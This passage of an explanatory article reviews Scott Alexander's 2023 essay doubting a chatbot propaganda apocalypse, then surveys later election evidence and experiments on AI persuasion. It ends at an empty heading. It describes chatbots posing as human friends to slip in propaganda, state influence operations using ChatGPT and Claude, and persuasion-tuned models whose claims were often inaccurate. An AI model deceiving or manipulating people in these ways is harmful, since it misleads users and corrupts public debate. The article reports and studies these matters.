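# Scott Alexander's scepticism about a chatbot propaganda apocalypse

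## The 2023 essay and its forecasts

*Mostly Skeptical Thoughts On The Chatbot Propaganda Apocalypse* is an essay by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. It came out in early February 2023; the *Astral Codex Ten Podcast* listing on Play Podcasts dates the audio version 7 February. About ten weeks earlier, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on text that can write and converse. Many people were trying it out, and commentators feared that chatbots would fill the internet with cheap, fluent propaganda. The essay explains why Alexander thought this fear was mostly overblown and gives five forecasts for 2030.

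Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation also includes content that people spread by mistake. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or group to shift opinion. Such operations used to require paying people to write. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online manipulation, wrote in *The Atlantic* that authorities in China began hiring people in 2004 to post pro-government comments, and that by 2016 these workers were posting an estimated 450 million comments a year. Software that writes like a person would remove most of that cost. Soon after ChatGPT's release, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicted that such tools would make astroturfing (the faking of grassroots support) "practically free and difficult to detect".

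### More arguments than anyone reads

Alexander starts with the simplest version of the fear, that chatbots will write disinformation at scale. He replies that Alex Berenson, a former newspaper reporter, already writes arguments against COVID vaccines, and does it better than Alexander expected chatbots to do "for many years". Yet most people have read nothing by Berenson, or have come across one or two pieces by accident. Alexander argues that media coverage and people's own reading and viewing habits limit their exposure to such arguments. A million chatbots writing like Berenson would change neither, since Berenson alone already writes more than most people will ever read.

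If distribution already limits how much propaganda reaches people, producing more text won't increase its reach. DiResta's figure for China can support the same conclusion. A government with money could produce hundreds of millions of comments a year before any LLM could help, so text was hardly scarce for the richest propagandists.

Scholars who later defended a similar view used the terms supply and demand, and readers now tend to attribute those terms to Alexander. In the essay, he writes about exposure and, later, social filters, but never uses the word "demand". Exposure differs from demand, or what people want to hear, because it covers whatever reaches them, wanted or not.

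Alexander considers the objection that a million disinformers might do better than one by tailoring the message, with one anti-vaccine argument for liberals, another for conservatives, and others for parents or the elderly. He accepts that this has some merit but expects the returns to diminish quickly, because human writers have already taken the obvious niches. Berenson, the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. each pitch vaccine scepticism to a different audience. Alexander asks how much another hundred people could add once ten are making differently pitched cases. That depends on how specific the tailoring can be. Ten pitches may well cover the demographic groups, but a chatbot in conversation can address an individual reader's particular doubts, which those pitches do not cover.

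Alexander's argument also takes the reach of propaganda as given, and he does not discuss how influence operations often try to change it. The Chinese commenters whom DiResta describes were there to create an illusion of popularity, and a South Korean operation of 2018 used an automated program to boost comments as well as post them. Where a platform promotes whatever looks popular, a crowd of fake accounts can alter what people see without adding any new arguments. The Berenson argument is therefore strong against the fear that chatbots will write propaganda, but weaker against the fear that they will make it look popular, and it does not cover chatbots that build relationships with people.

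### Philosophy Bear's worry

Alexander grants that last point, and most of the essay is about it. The worry comes from Philosophy bear, a pseudonymous left-wing blogger with a long-running interest in class and automation. In the passage Alexander quotes, Bear argues that running machine-learning models takes expensive hardware, so the wealthy will command "vast armies of bots" and erode what democracy the internet has. Bear adds that charging fees to keep the bots out would also make the internet less democratic, and advises people to log off and build connections and organisations in real life. Alexander warns that he is working from his own understanding of the argument and that any errors are his.

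He draws two scenarios from it. In the Medium Bad Scenario, chatbots turn up in people's Twitter replies and private messages, posing as friendly strangers who want to tell them about the dangers of COVID vaccines. If someone responds, the chatbot patiently explains the anti-vaccine case and answers each question and objection. Alexander names two ways in which this differs from Berenson: people no longer have to go looking for the disinformation, and it targets the points they are least certain about. Either difference would be enough to get around the bottleneck.

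In the slower Very Bad Scenario, half of a person's online friends are secretly "propagandabots", Alexander's word for chatbot accounts that pose as people to push a message. The person has known these friends for months or years, and follows and trusts their accounts. Nearly everything the accounts post is good, but now and then one mentions a grandmother who got a COVID vaccine and died instantly. People decide what to believe partly by noticing what their friends believe, and in this scenario that habit would mislead them.

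The Lawfare article had described much the same thing, an account that posts recipes or stories about its dog for months before slipping in an opinion. An older essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, gives a reason to take the slow version more seriously than the fast one. It argues that friends and partners probably change people's views far more than messages do, so AIs could have a very large effect without superhuman skill at persuasion if people spend a lot of time with them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was still warning of "smarter, more realistic fake friends" two and a half years after Alexander wrote.

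### Alexander's replies

Alexander says he worries more about these scenarios than about "Berenson-bot", but expects them to come true "to a very limited degree or not at all". He gives seven replies, arguing in some that the bots will fail and in others that they will succeed at something else.

Alexander begins with social filters, using himself as an example. He writes that, as a famous blogger, he already lives among "hordes of people with mediocre arguing skills" who fake shallow friendships to win his support, and that he can block out almost all of their efforts. He engages with people he knows, people some community vaguely vouches for, and people who have said other interesting things. Other celebrities accept replies only from accounts they follow. He doubts that famous people end up with stranger beliefs than others, although they face far more of this pressure. Ordinary users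 have settled into small, village-like communities, with jargon and standards of discussion that an off-the-shelf chatbot probably could not reproduce.

This is a pretty good defence against strangers in the replies. It works much less well against the patient fake friend, because such a bot would spend months acquiring standing in a community and a record of interesting remarks. The comparison with fame also depends on the word "mediocre", since Alexander has been pestered by weak arguers and a better one might get through. He himself notes a further difficulty, that some people do answer random bad-faith objections on Twitter. He jokes that they are "already in Hell", so bots can hardly add to their suffering, and then admits to "a hole in my mental map" where chatbots might do some mischief.

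Alexander also suggests technical defences in case manners fail to keep chatbots out. He thinks that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, could last a while, since the owner of a botnet may be unable to deploy at scale any advanced AI that can solve them. After that, sites could ask users to prove they are human. Forgers can fake a driving licence or a video, but Google or Facebook could vouch that an account has received normal-looking messages for many years. As a last resort, sites could charge for accounts. A propagandist could pay for one account but not for a separate one for each of thousands of targets, and a moderator would notice a single account that messaged thousands of people.

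Alexander does not insist that any of these measures would work. He argues that well before logging off becomes sensible advice, social media companies will have strong reasons to take draconian steps, and users will have strong reasons to accept them. He worries more that governments and corporations will use bots as an excuse to strip people of privacy. The security technologist Bruce Schneier had been more pessimistic about whether such measures exist. In *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (2020), he wrote that no authentication system both protects privacy and scales to billions of users, that fake accounts in the names of real people were already common, and that disguise always seems to stay a step ahead of detection. The two disagree less than it appears, since Alexander expects the solution to reduce privacy.

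Charging for accounts would price out an operator who needs one account per victim, as in the Medium Bad Scenario. But an account with ten thousand followers reaches all of them for a single fee, and the Very Bad Scenario includes influencers as well as friends. A fee is also a smaller obstacle to a state than to a petty swindler, and Bear had made a similar point about money and bots.

Alexander also argues that fear of backlash could deter propagandists. He thinks a chatbot has to build a close relationship with someone and then exploit it to be dangerous. If he learned that a friend he had talked to every day for a year was really a chatbot run by Pepsi, he would never buy another can of Pepsi. He admits that turning against communism because some pro-communist hackers ran such a bot would be less reasonable, but he expects people to do it anyway out of anger and a sense of betrayal. He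 therefore thinks companies, PR firms and governments will have chatbots that push their messages but might avoid befriending people under false pretences.

Pepsi is the most favourable example Alexander could have picked, because it has a brand to protect and is the obvious suspect when a bot recommends Pepsi. Backlash deters only an operator whom the victims can identify and who has a reputation to protect. An anonymous group has no such reputation, and a foreign intelligence service that only wants Americans to distrust one another may not mind when its bots are exposed. An operator could even run bots in a rival's name so that the rival gets the blame. Alexander's other example is also a problem for his argument. He says that Israel has a programme of volunteers who support it in comment sections, and that people now accuse almost any pro-Israel commenter of belonging to it. He does not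 know whether the programme has been worth the backlash, but by his account the prospect of backlash did not stop a government from setting it up.

Alexander seems proudest of his reply that propaganda chatbots would help the establishment more than its opponents. In news stories, he says, these bots are always spreading COVID disinformation, which he calls "the most unpopular topic in the world" and which governments, social media companies and AI companies are all eager to censor. He thinks the side with ten times the people and a hundred times the institutional support will surely win the race to use the technology. Mainstream chatbots already recite liberal pieties, he argues, and will be on "version 10.0" before anyone has a working disinformation bot. The bigger danger would then be that chatbots lock in establishment narratives and drown out dissent, and he asks readers who cannot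 worry about that in the United States to worry about it in China. Alexander had never seen anyone make this argument. The philosopher Dan Williams has since made a similar one, calling the prospect of establishment propaganda outcompeting its opponents "a genuine danger" and rejecting the assumption that AI helps only disinformers.

As evidence, Alexander edited in a reader's comment about a study of Twitter bots. In that study, 83.1% of bot tweets about climate change supported activism and 16.9% supported scepticism. The abstract recommends teaching people to spot "malicious" sceptical bots while using "benign" ones to popularise science, which illustrates his suspicion that respectable people object to bots selectively. The percentages are weak evidence. They don't measure whether the tweets changed anyone's mind, and they would show a special advantage for the establishment only if human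 tweets on the subject were less lopsided. The study also predates ChatGPT.

This reply is in some tension with the one about Pepsi. Established institutions have the most reputation to lose, so if backlash deters anyone, it should deter them and leave the fake-friend method to people with nothing to lose. Alexander admits it is possible that only disinformers would be "evil enough" to use bots that pretend to be friends, but he does not trust the establishment to hold back. He cites the unstoppable stream of fundraising texts from Nancy Pelosi that followed one small donation to the Democrats. In any case, the argument changes whose propagandabots one should fear but gives no reason to relax about them.

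Alexander then calls it "obviously true" that the new chatbots, like the old spambots, will mainly be used to promote cryptocurrency scams. Politics is one of the worst subjects for a bot, because people rarely change their minds on major political debates, even under pressure from friends. It is easier to sell them a Ponzi scheme or make them feel slightly warmer towards a corporation. Bots will also crowd out other bots. A person with room for five bot friends and twenty bot influencers will probably fill most of those places with bots that never mention politics. Like the Berenson argument, this one relies on the scarcity of attention. It is a good argument against the fear of political propaganda, but it offers little reassurance about people befriending bots. It also depends on the claim that people rarely change their minds in political arguments, which researchers later tested directly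 with AI.

Alexander expects that even a successful defence against chatbots will make people miss some chance friendships, though he thinks the loss may be small. A woman he did not know once messaged him on Facebook wanting to be friends, and he was about to block her as obvious spam when she added that she read his blog. They had a good conversation. If bots learn to say such things, he will block more people like her, and he will be slower to debate strangers or befriend someone who is only a name and a profile picture.

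Finally, he suggests that the danger is self-limiting. Chatbots that make poor friends and debate partners pose little threat, while good ones would bring benefits in those roles. He declines to say how this would work out. This is the weakest of the seven arguments, because a good chatbot need not be an honest one. In the Very Bad Scenario, the bots' posts are already mostly excellent, which is why people believe the one about the grandmother.

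### Five forecasts for 2030

Alexander was uneasy about the whole exercise. In the early 2000s, he recalls, "we all assumed the Internet would be a force for reason and enlightenment", and the scale of that failure left him reluctant ever again to predict that anything about online discourse would go well. His optimism about bots might look just as naive by the 2030s. He also expected to look wrong in any event, since the apocalypse is a popular belief "without any clear definition" and there would surely be some celebrated cases of chatbots causing trouble. He went on record as doubting only "the strongest form of this thesis", and attached these probabilities, in which "ACX" is his blog:

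| Forecast for 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of ACX readers say that they have had "a good friend for more than a month" who turned out, unknown to them, to be a chatbot, or who they "strongly suspect may have been a chatbot" | 95% |
| Asked "what percent of people they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots", ACX readers give a median answer of "5% or less" | 85% |
| The median answer to the same question is "1% or less" | 60% |
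| An AI is unable to write "blog posts as good as a 75th percentile ACX post", in Alexander's judgment | 45% |
| Humans write "the majority of the top 10 blogs in Substack's Politics category"; blogs of uncertain authorship do not count either way | 90% |

Alexander may settle the question about friends by common sense if the answer is obvious, and by a survey of his readers if it is not. The 2022 survey had 7,341 respondents, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023). With that many respondents, the forecast would still hold if about 700 reported a chatbot friend. The 10% threshold is fair, though it may sound lenient, because the Very Bad Scenario has bots making up half of everyone's online friends. In an earlier post, excerpted in the Play Podcasts listing, Alexander called his readers "a heavily-selected population" from whom results do not necessarily generalise. People who read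 long essays about AI may also be harder to fool than most.

A more serious problem is that the questions about friends and followed accounts measure suspicion. A bot that nobody suspects adds nothing to either count, so better disguises make these forecasts more likely to come true. The rule about Substack has a similar effect, because a blog that successfully hides its authorship isn't counted. None of the five forecasts covers the Medium Bad Scenario or measures whether bots changed anyone's opinion, so all five could come true even if chatbots in the replies had talked many people out of vaccination.

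Alexander gave a 45% chance that AI would be unable to match a blog post better than three-quarters of his own, which leaves a 55% chance that it could. His test was demanding, because the AI fails if there is any kind of post it cannot imitate, whether data analysis, fiction or book reviews, or if it says false things more often than he does. He also thought it 90% likely that humans would still write most of the top political blogs. Together, these forecasts imply at least a 45% chance of both happening, though he does not spell this out. The same calculation with the forecast about friends gives at least 50%. He therefore expected that even very good machine writing would mostly fail to win readers or friends under a false identity.

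Alexander's later work does not suggest that he expects AI to stay weak. When a group of forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human experts within a few years, he turned their draft into a story. The forecasters credited the fun parts to him and the boring parts to themselves in a note that the podcasters Hanna and Bender read aloud with some scorn.

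## Supply, demand and elections since 2023

Later in 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier made a scholarly case for the point Alexander had illustrated with the example of Alex Berenson. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, they argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does.

### Why more misinformation might change little

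Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but they think the extra supply will spread only if people want misinformation they cannot find, or if producers have so far been unable to make enough of it. They believe neither condition holds. Making up a story already costs almost nothing, and many false posts go unnoticed. They also doubt that many people are looking for falsehoods that the internet fails to provide. Readers care less about the details of a false story than about the broad narrative it supports, so existing stories can meet the demand.

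Their evidence is mostly about who consumes this material. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, and a small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption. These people have no special access to it, but they tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they go looking for it. Similarly, conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. Attention is also finite, so anything AI adds has to compete with what people already spend time on. Personalising messages does not solve this problem, because the messages still have to reach people, and the cost of doing that is the main constraint.

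The three researchers also note that people consume far more reliable content than misleading content. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for misinformation to overtake it. They knew of no argument for such a large imbalance. But the estimate covers everything the public consumes, and a propagandist who wants to shift a few thousand votes in a close race, or to keep some partisans angry, does not need misinformation to overtake the news.

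They limit their claim to wealthy democracies with competitive media, and say that AI might do more harm elsewhere. In a footnote they set aside Alexander's main worry, the Very Bad Scenario, in which chatbots posing as people could form relationships at scale and then feed misinformation to their new friends. They call this possibility "entirely speculative". Their argument therefore supports him only where he was already confident.

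Simon and Altay returned to relationships in a longer paper, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), which compares AI companions with romantic partners. Researchers have found little evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's, and couples mostly agree from the start because people choose partners with similar views. Simon and Altay therefore question whether a chatbot would do much better than a spouse. This is a fair challenge to the older claim, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, that friends and partners change people's views more than messages do. However, couples who already agree are a poor test of whether a companion who disagrees could change someone's views. Simon and Altay also point out that people who grow attached to chatbots still know they are artificial, which may limit the chatbots' influence, but this doesn't apply to a bot that passes as human.

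### Cheaper campaigns and new tactics

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) made the opposing case in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, published in January 2023, a few weeks before Alexander's essay. They predicted that language models would lower the cost of influence operations, attract new propagandists and make new tactics possible. The team came from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, and included Renée DiResta.

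They give a simple calculation for the cost of writing. Suppose that a worker can write *L*<sub>h</sub> posts in an hour or review *L*<sub>r</sub> posts written by a model, and that a fraction *p* of the model's posts are good enough to use. If running the model costs next to nothing, using it is cheaper than paying people to write whenever

*L*<sub>r</sub> / *L*<sub>h</sub> > 1 / *p*.

The right-hand side is the average number of posts the worker has to read to find a usable one. If a fifth of the posts are usable, the model saves money as long as the worker can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Even 2022 models could probably meet that standard for crude campaigns.

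Simon, Altay and Mercier could accept all of this, since they agree that production is getting cheaper. The disagreement is over whether cheaper writing also helps a campaign reach people, and Goldstein and colleagues give reasons to think it does. Platforms have often caught networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted identical text. A model can word each account's posts differently, which may keep the network running for longer and make a small group look like a crowd. Models could also talk to targets one by one, which would otherwise require paying a person for every conversation.

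Scarce attention gives much less protection to a legislator's office, which is supposed to read and answer its mail, than to someone who can scroll past a post. In one field experiment that Goldstein and colleagues cite, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators. Students wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the other half. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails slightly less often than to the students' emails on some topics, and equally often on others.

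### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

The website DCWeekly.org offers a partial test of both views, because its operators adopted AI partway through their campaign. The site was part of an influence operation with ties to Russia and posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023.

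Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied its stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From then on, its operators used GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the copying stopped and the model sometimes left notes in the published text. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump "in accordance with the provided context". Other notes showed that the operators also used AI to score stories for importance, presumably to help choose what to publish.

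Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The figure is fairly cautious because the researchers compared the AI period with the site's busier months and left out a slump just before the change. The range of topics also widened. An entropy score, which is higher when topics are more evenly mixed, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site wrote more about guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

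Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment to compare the persuasiveness of ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. They assigned articles to participants, asked about their views, and analysed answers from 880 American adults. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

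AI therefore let the operators produce much more text with no clear loss of quality, roughly as Goldstein and colleagues had predicted. The researchers acknowledge that something else may have changed at the site in September 2023. They also did not measure whether the audience grew, and a survey experiment can't show this because its participants have already agreed to read what they are given.

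DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen carefully crafted fictions. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the best-known one, that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the site's thousands of rewritten news stories served mainly as a backdrop that made it look real. The case fits the view that reach is the bottleneck, since other people's accounts provided the reach. But it also shows that propagandists can use cheap articles that hardly anyone reads to make a few false stories look credible, which the supply-and-demand argument does not account for.

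The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023, and similar sites appeared within months. The backlash Alexander counted on is a weak deterrent when operators can replace an exposed website cheaply.

### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators expected AI to disrupt them. Simon and Altay gathered counts of how much AI-generated material people had actually found:

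| Place | What was counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content examined by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |

In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. They add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, even poor data would probably have shown signs of it, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results.

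This is good evidence that deepfakes did not dominate the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about chatbots. People can often recognise a fake video or recording, but a fluent comment gives little sign of who or what wrote it, and Wack and colleagues were helped by model-generated notes that had been left behind by mistake. A count of viral fakes could therefore miss many machine-written replies.

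Simon and Altay also rely on older research showing that political persuasion is difficult. They cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. This is a strong reason not to worry if AI propaganda works like a leaflet or a television advertisement, but a chatbot that answers a voter's own objections may work differently.

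Voters were also consulting chatbots openly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 election for *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to look up current affairs or political issues before the vote. The researchers then asked 1,147 other people to look into political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the chatbot group's beliefs improved about as much as the search group's.

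The trial found no sign that chatbots misinformed people more than search engines did, but it doesn't quite prove that the two are equally good. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their scale as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.13, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the same study, warns that other research by the institute has found AI models becoming more persuasive.

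### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns were using AI much more by the American midterm elections of November 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from the Chinese state news agency, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. That averages over $600,000 per ad. Generating a video costs very little, so most of the money presumably went to showing the ads to people, as one would expect if reach is the bottleneck.

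The ads do not seem to have worked especially well. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists, after their party's heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race for the Democrats. But an election result can't show how many votes an ad moved, and Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes.

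Foreign operations were also active. In October, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 released two fake videos, probably made with AI, accusing a Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. Making the videos was easier than spreading them, which required other people's followers. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a month-old account with few followers posted the videos, and 15 suspected bots shared them immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings took up one of the videos, and it passed 850,000 views within a day of its release. At least one of those three had advertised for paid partnerships.

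Darren Linvill, who tracks such campaigns at Clemson and worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but said propagandists can reinforce what people already believe. This is close to the argument from demand, though reinforcement is not harmless. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea analyses online threats, thought the late posts were meant to stir up emotion and affect turnout, and a campaign can do that without changing anyone's opinion.

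Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an October report in which OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and legitimate outlets published some of it. This counts against the claim that supply hardly matters. The general public may have all the misinformation it wants, but an editor at a small outlet may well be short of articles, and a story published there gains credibility from the outlet. Publication doesn't show that many people read or believed the stories, however.

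AI may also help propagandists plan. Drozdiak reported in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) that American adversaries had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, although it was unclear whether they were using the same tactics on the midterms. Senator Mark Warner said the tools could help them choose which audiences to target. If so, AI would reduce part of the cost of reaching people, a cost that Simon, Altay and Mercier had expected it to leave largely unchanged.

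They had also credited journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in rich democracies. That protection can weaken. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026), the Trump administration had scaled back federal efforts against foreign disinformation while the Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns continued.

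In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which AI propaganda improves quickly, regulation is patchy, and people look back on 2021 as a time of less censorship and polarisation. He was right that propagandists would use AI, but the evidence from the 2024 and 2026 elections does not show that AI propaganda has caused a general decline in public debate.

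### Does the establishment gain most?

Alexander expected propaganda chatbots to help the establishment more than its opponents. Governments do use AI for propaganda, but in the best-documented cases they use it abroad, where they are outsiders spreading the sort of disinformation Alexander expected to lose out. In the United States, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) found that the vast majority of the AI ads came from Republican campaigns. The party holding the White House was therefore the heaviest user, and it still lost badly. Powerful groups may adopt the tools first without gaining much from them.

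Contrary to Alexander's prediction, Simon and Altay assume that cheaper, better content helps people who produce misinformation proportionally more than it helps news organisations. They reason that news organisations adopt AI cautiously because they have reputations to protect, and gain less from lower costs because they can already afford good work. People who produce misinformation have little reputation to lose. Simon and Altay still expect the overall effect on elections to be small.

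The chatbots that people consult openly fit Alexander's prediction better. Their owners do not have to compete for attention, because the public comes to them. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. In the British trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that people who researched an issue moved about as far towards progressive views with a search engine as with a chatbot. Chatbots therefore had no special effect, and the shift does not confirm Alexander's remark about liberal pieties.

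*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what elites would do if AI made persuasion cheap. In the model, a ruling elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change at random from one period to the next. It needs the support of at least half the public to act. It can pay to shift public support, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

If *p* is the share of the public that supports one of the policies and *p*′ is the share after the elite has intervened, a single elite always chooses a level of support for which

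|*p*′ − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|.

The elite either leaves public opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. An even split insures the elite against a change in its own preferences. If 80% of the public supports today's policy and the elite wants the opposite tomorrow, it will have to shift opinion by 30 percentage points. If the public is evenly divided, the elite can get either policy by persuading very few people. Cheaper persuasion lets the elite divide the public faster.

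When two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win over. The elite in office may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that reversing it would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. The cheaper persuasion is, the larger that majority must be. In Kunievsky's simulations, when persuasion is cheap enough, no majority is safe and both elites go back to favouring an even split. When it is expensive, they may keep the public more united.

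The model assumes much of what is in dispute. In it, everyone can be persuaded at some price, opinion changes only when the ruling elite pays to change it, and nobody argues back while that elite is in office. "Polarisation" means only an even split on one question, not hostility between the two sides. Because the model gives the advantage in persuasion to whoever is in power, it can't support Alexander's claim that the establishment will have that advantage. It does suggest that he may have feared the wrong result, since a ruler with cheap persuasion and no serious rival might prefer to keep the public divided rather than lock in its own narratives.

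## Experiments on AI that argues in conversation

Alexander's opening argument assumes that propagandists have plenty of arguments but too little exposure. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* argues instead that persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". A campaign can print a million leaflets, but it can't give a million voters an evening each with someone who knows them and answers their objections. Political persuasion may have small effects partly because each person gets only a few minutes of it. A chatbot could hold long, personal conversations with each voter for very little money.

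This is the best reply to the Berenson argument, because it applies even if another million articles would change little. But it is mostly an argument about long acquaintance. Alexander doubted that brief contact with an untrusted party could easily change what people do, because evolution should have made people hard to manipulate. He gave a 30% chance that companion bots with about as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called his numbers "very made-up". Most experiments since then have tested brief conversations.

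### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. It drew on 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

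Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model had a 41% larger effect. With the newer GPT-4.5, the effect of a conversation was 52% larger than that of a message. This supports the interaction-time argument, although a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

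The researchers then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In one method, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. This model then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. *Risks from AI persuasion* had described a hypothetical effort to get this kind of training data by spending $100 million on 30 million ten-minute chats, but far less data turned out to be enough to help.

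The same method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This counts against Alexander's expectation that the establishment will be on "version 10.0" before anyone has a working disinformation bot. Even if dissidents always have worse models, those models can still be good at persuading people.

Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt. The best of the eight tested was an instruction to use facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views first, did worse than the basic prompt. The forum post included a guess that AI would persuade more through rhetorical flourish and faked empathy than through careful argument. In these experiments,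 the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

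Falsehood itself did not seem to help. When told to make things up, one model made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of good facts. A propagandist would then have little reason to ask for lies or to remove them.

### Candidates and a ballot measure

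Lin, Rand and colleagues published a companion study in *Nature* on the same day. Before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author of the study, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

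The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the shift also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They say about a third of the effect remained after a month. Facts again seemed important. When the researchers stopped the bots from using them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

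People can warm to a candidate without changing their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American bots seldom changed how people planned to vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 people in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention. One in 25 would decide many close races, but only if a campaign could get most of the electorate to talk to its chatbot.

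### AI against expert persuaders

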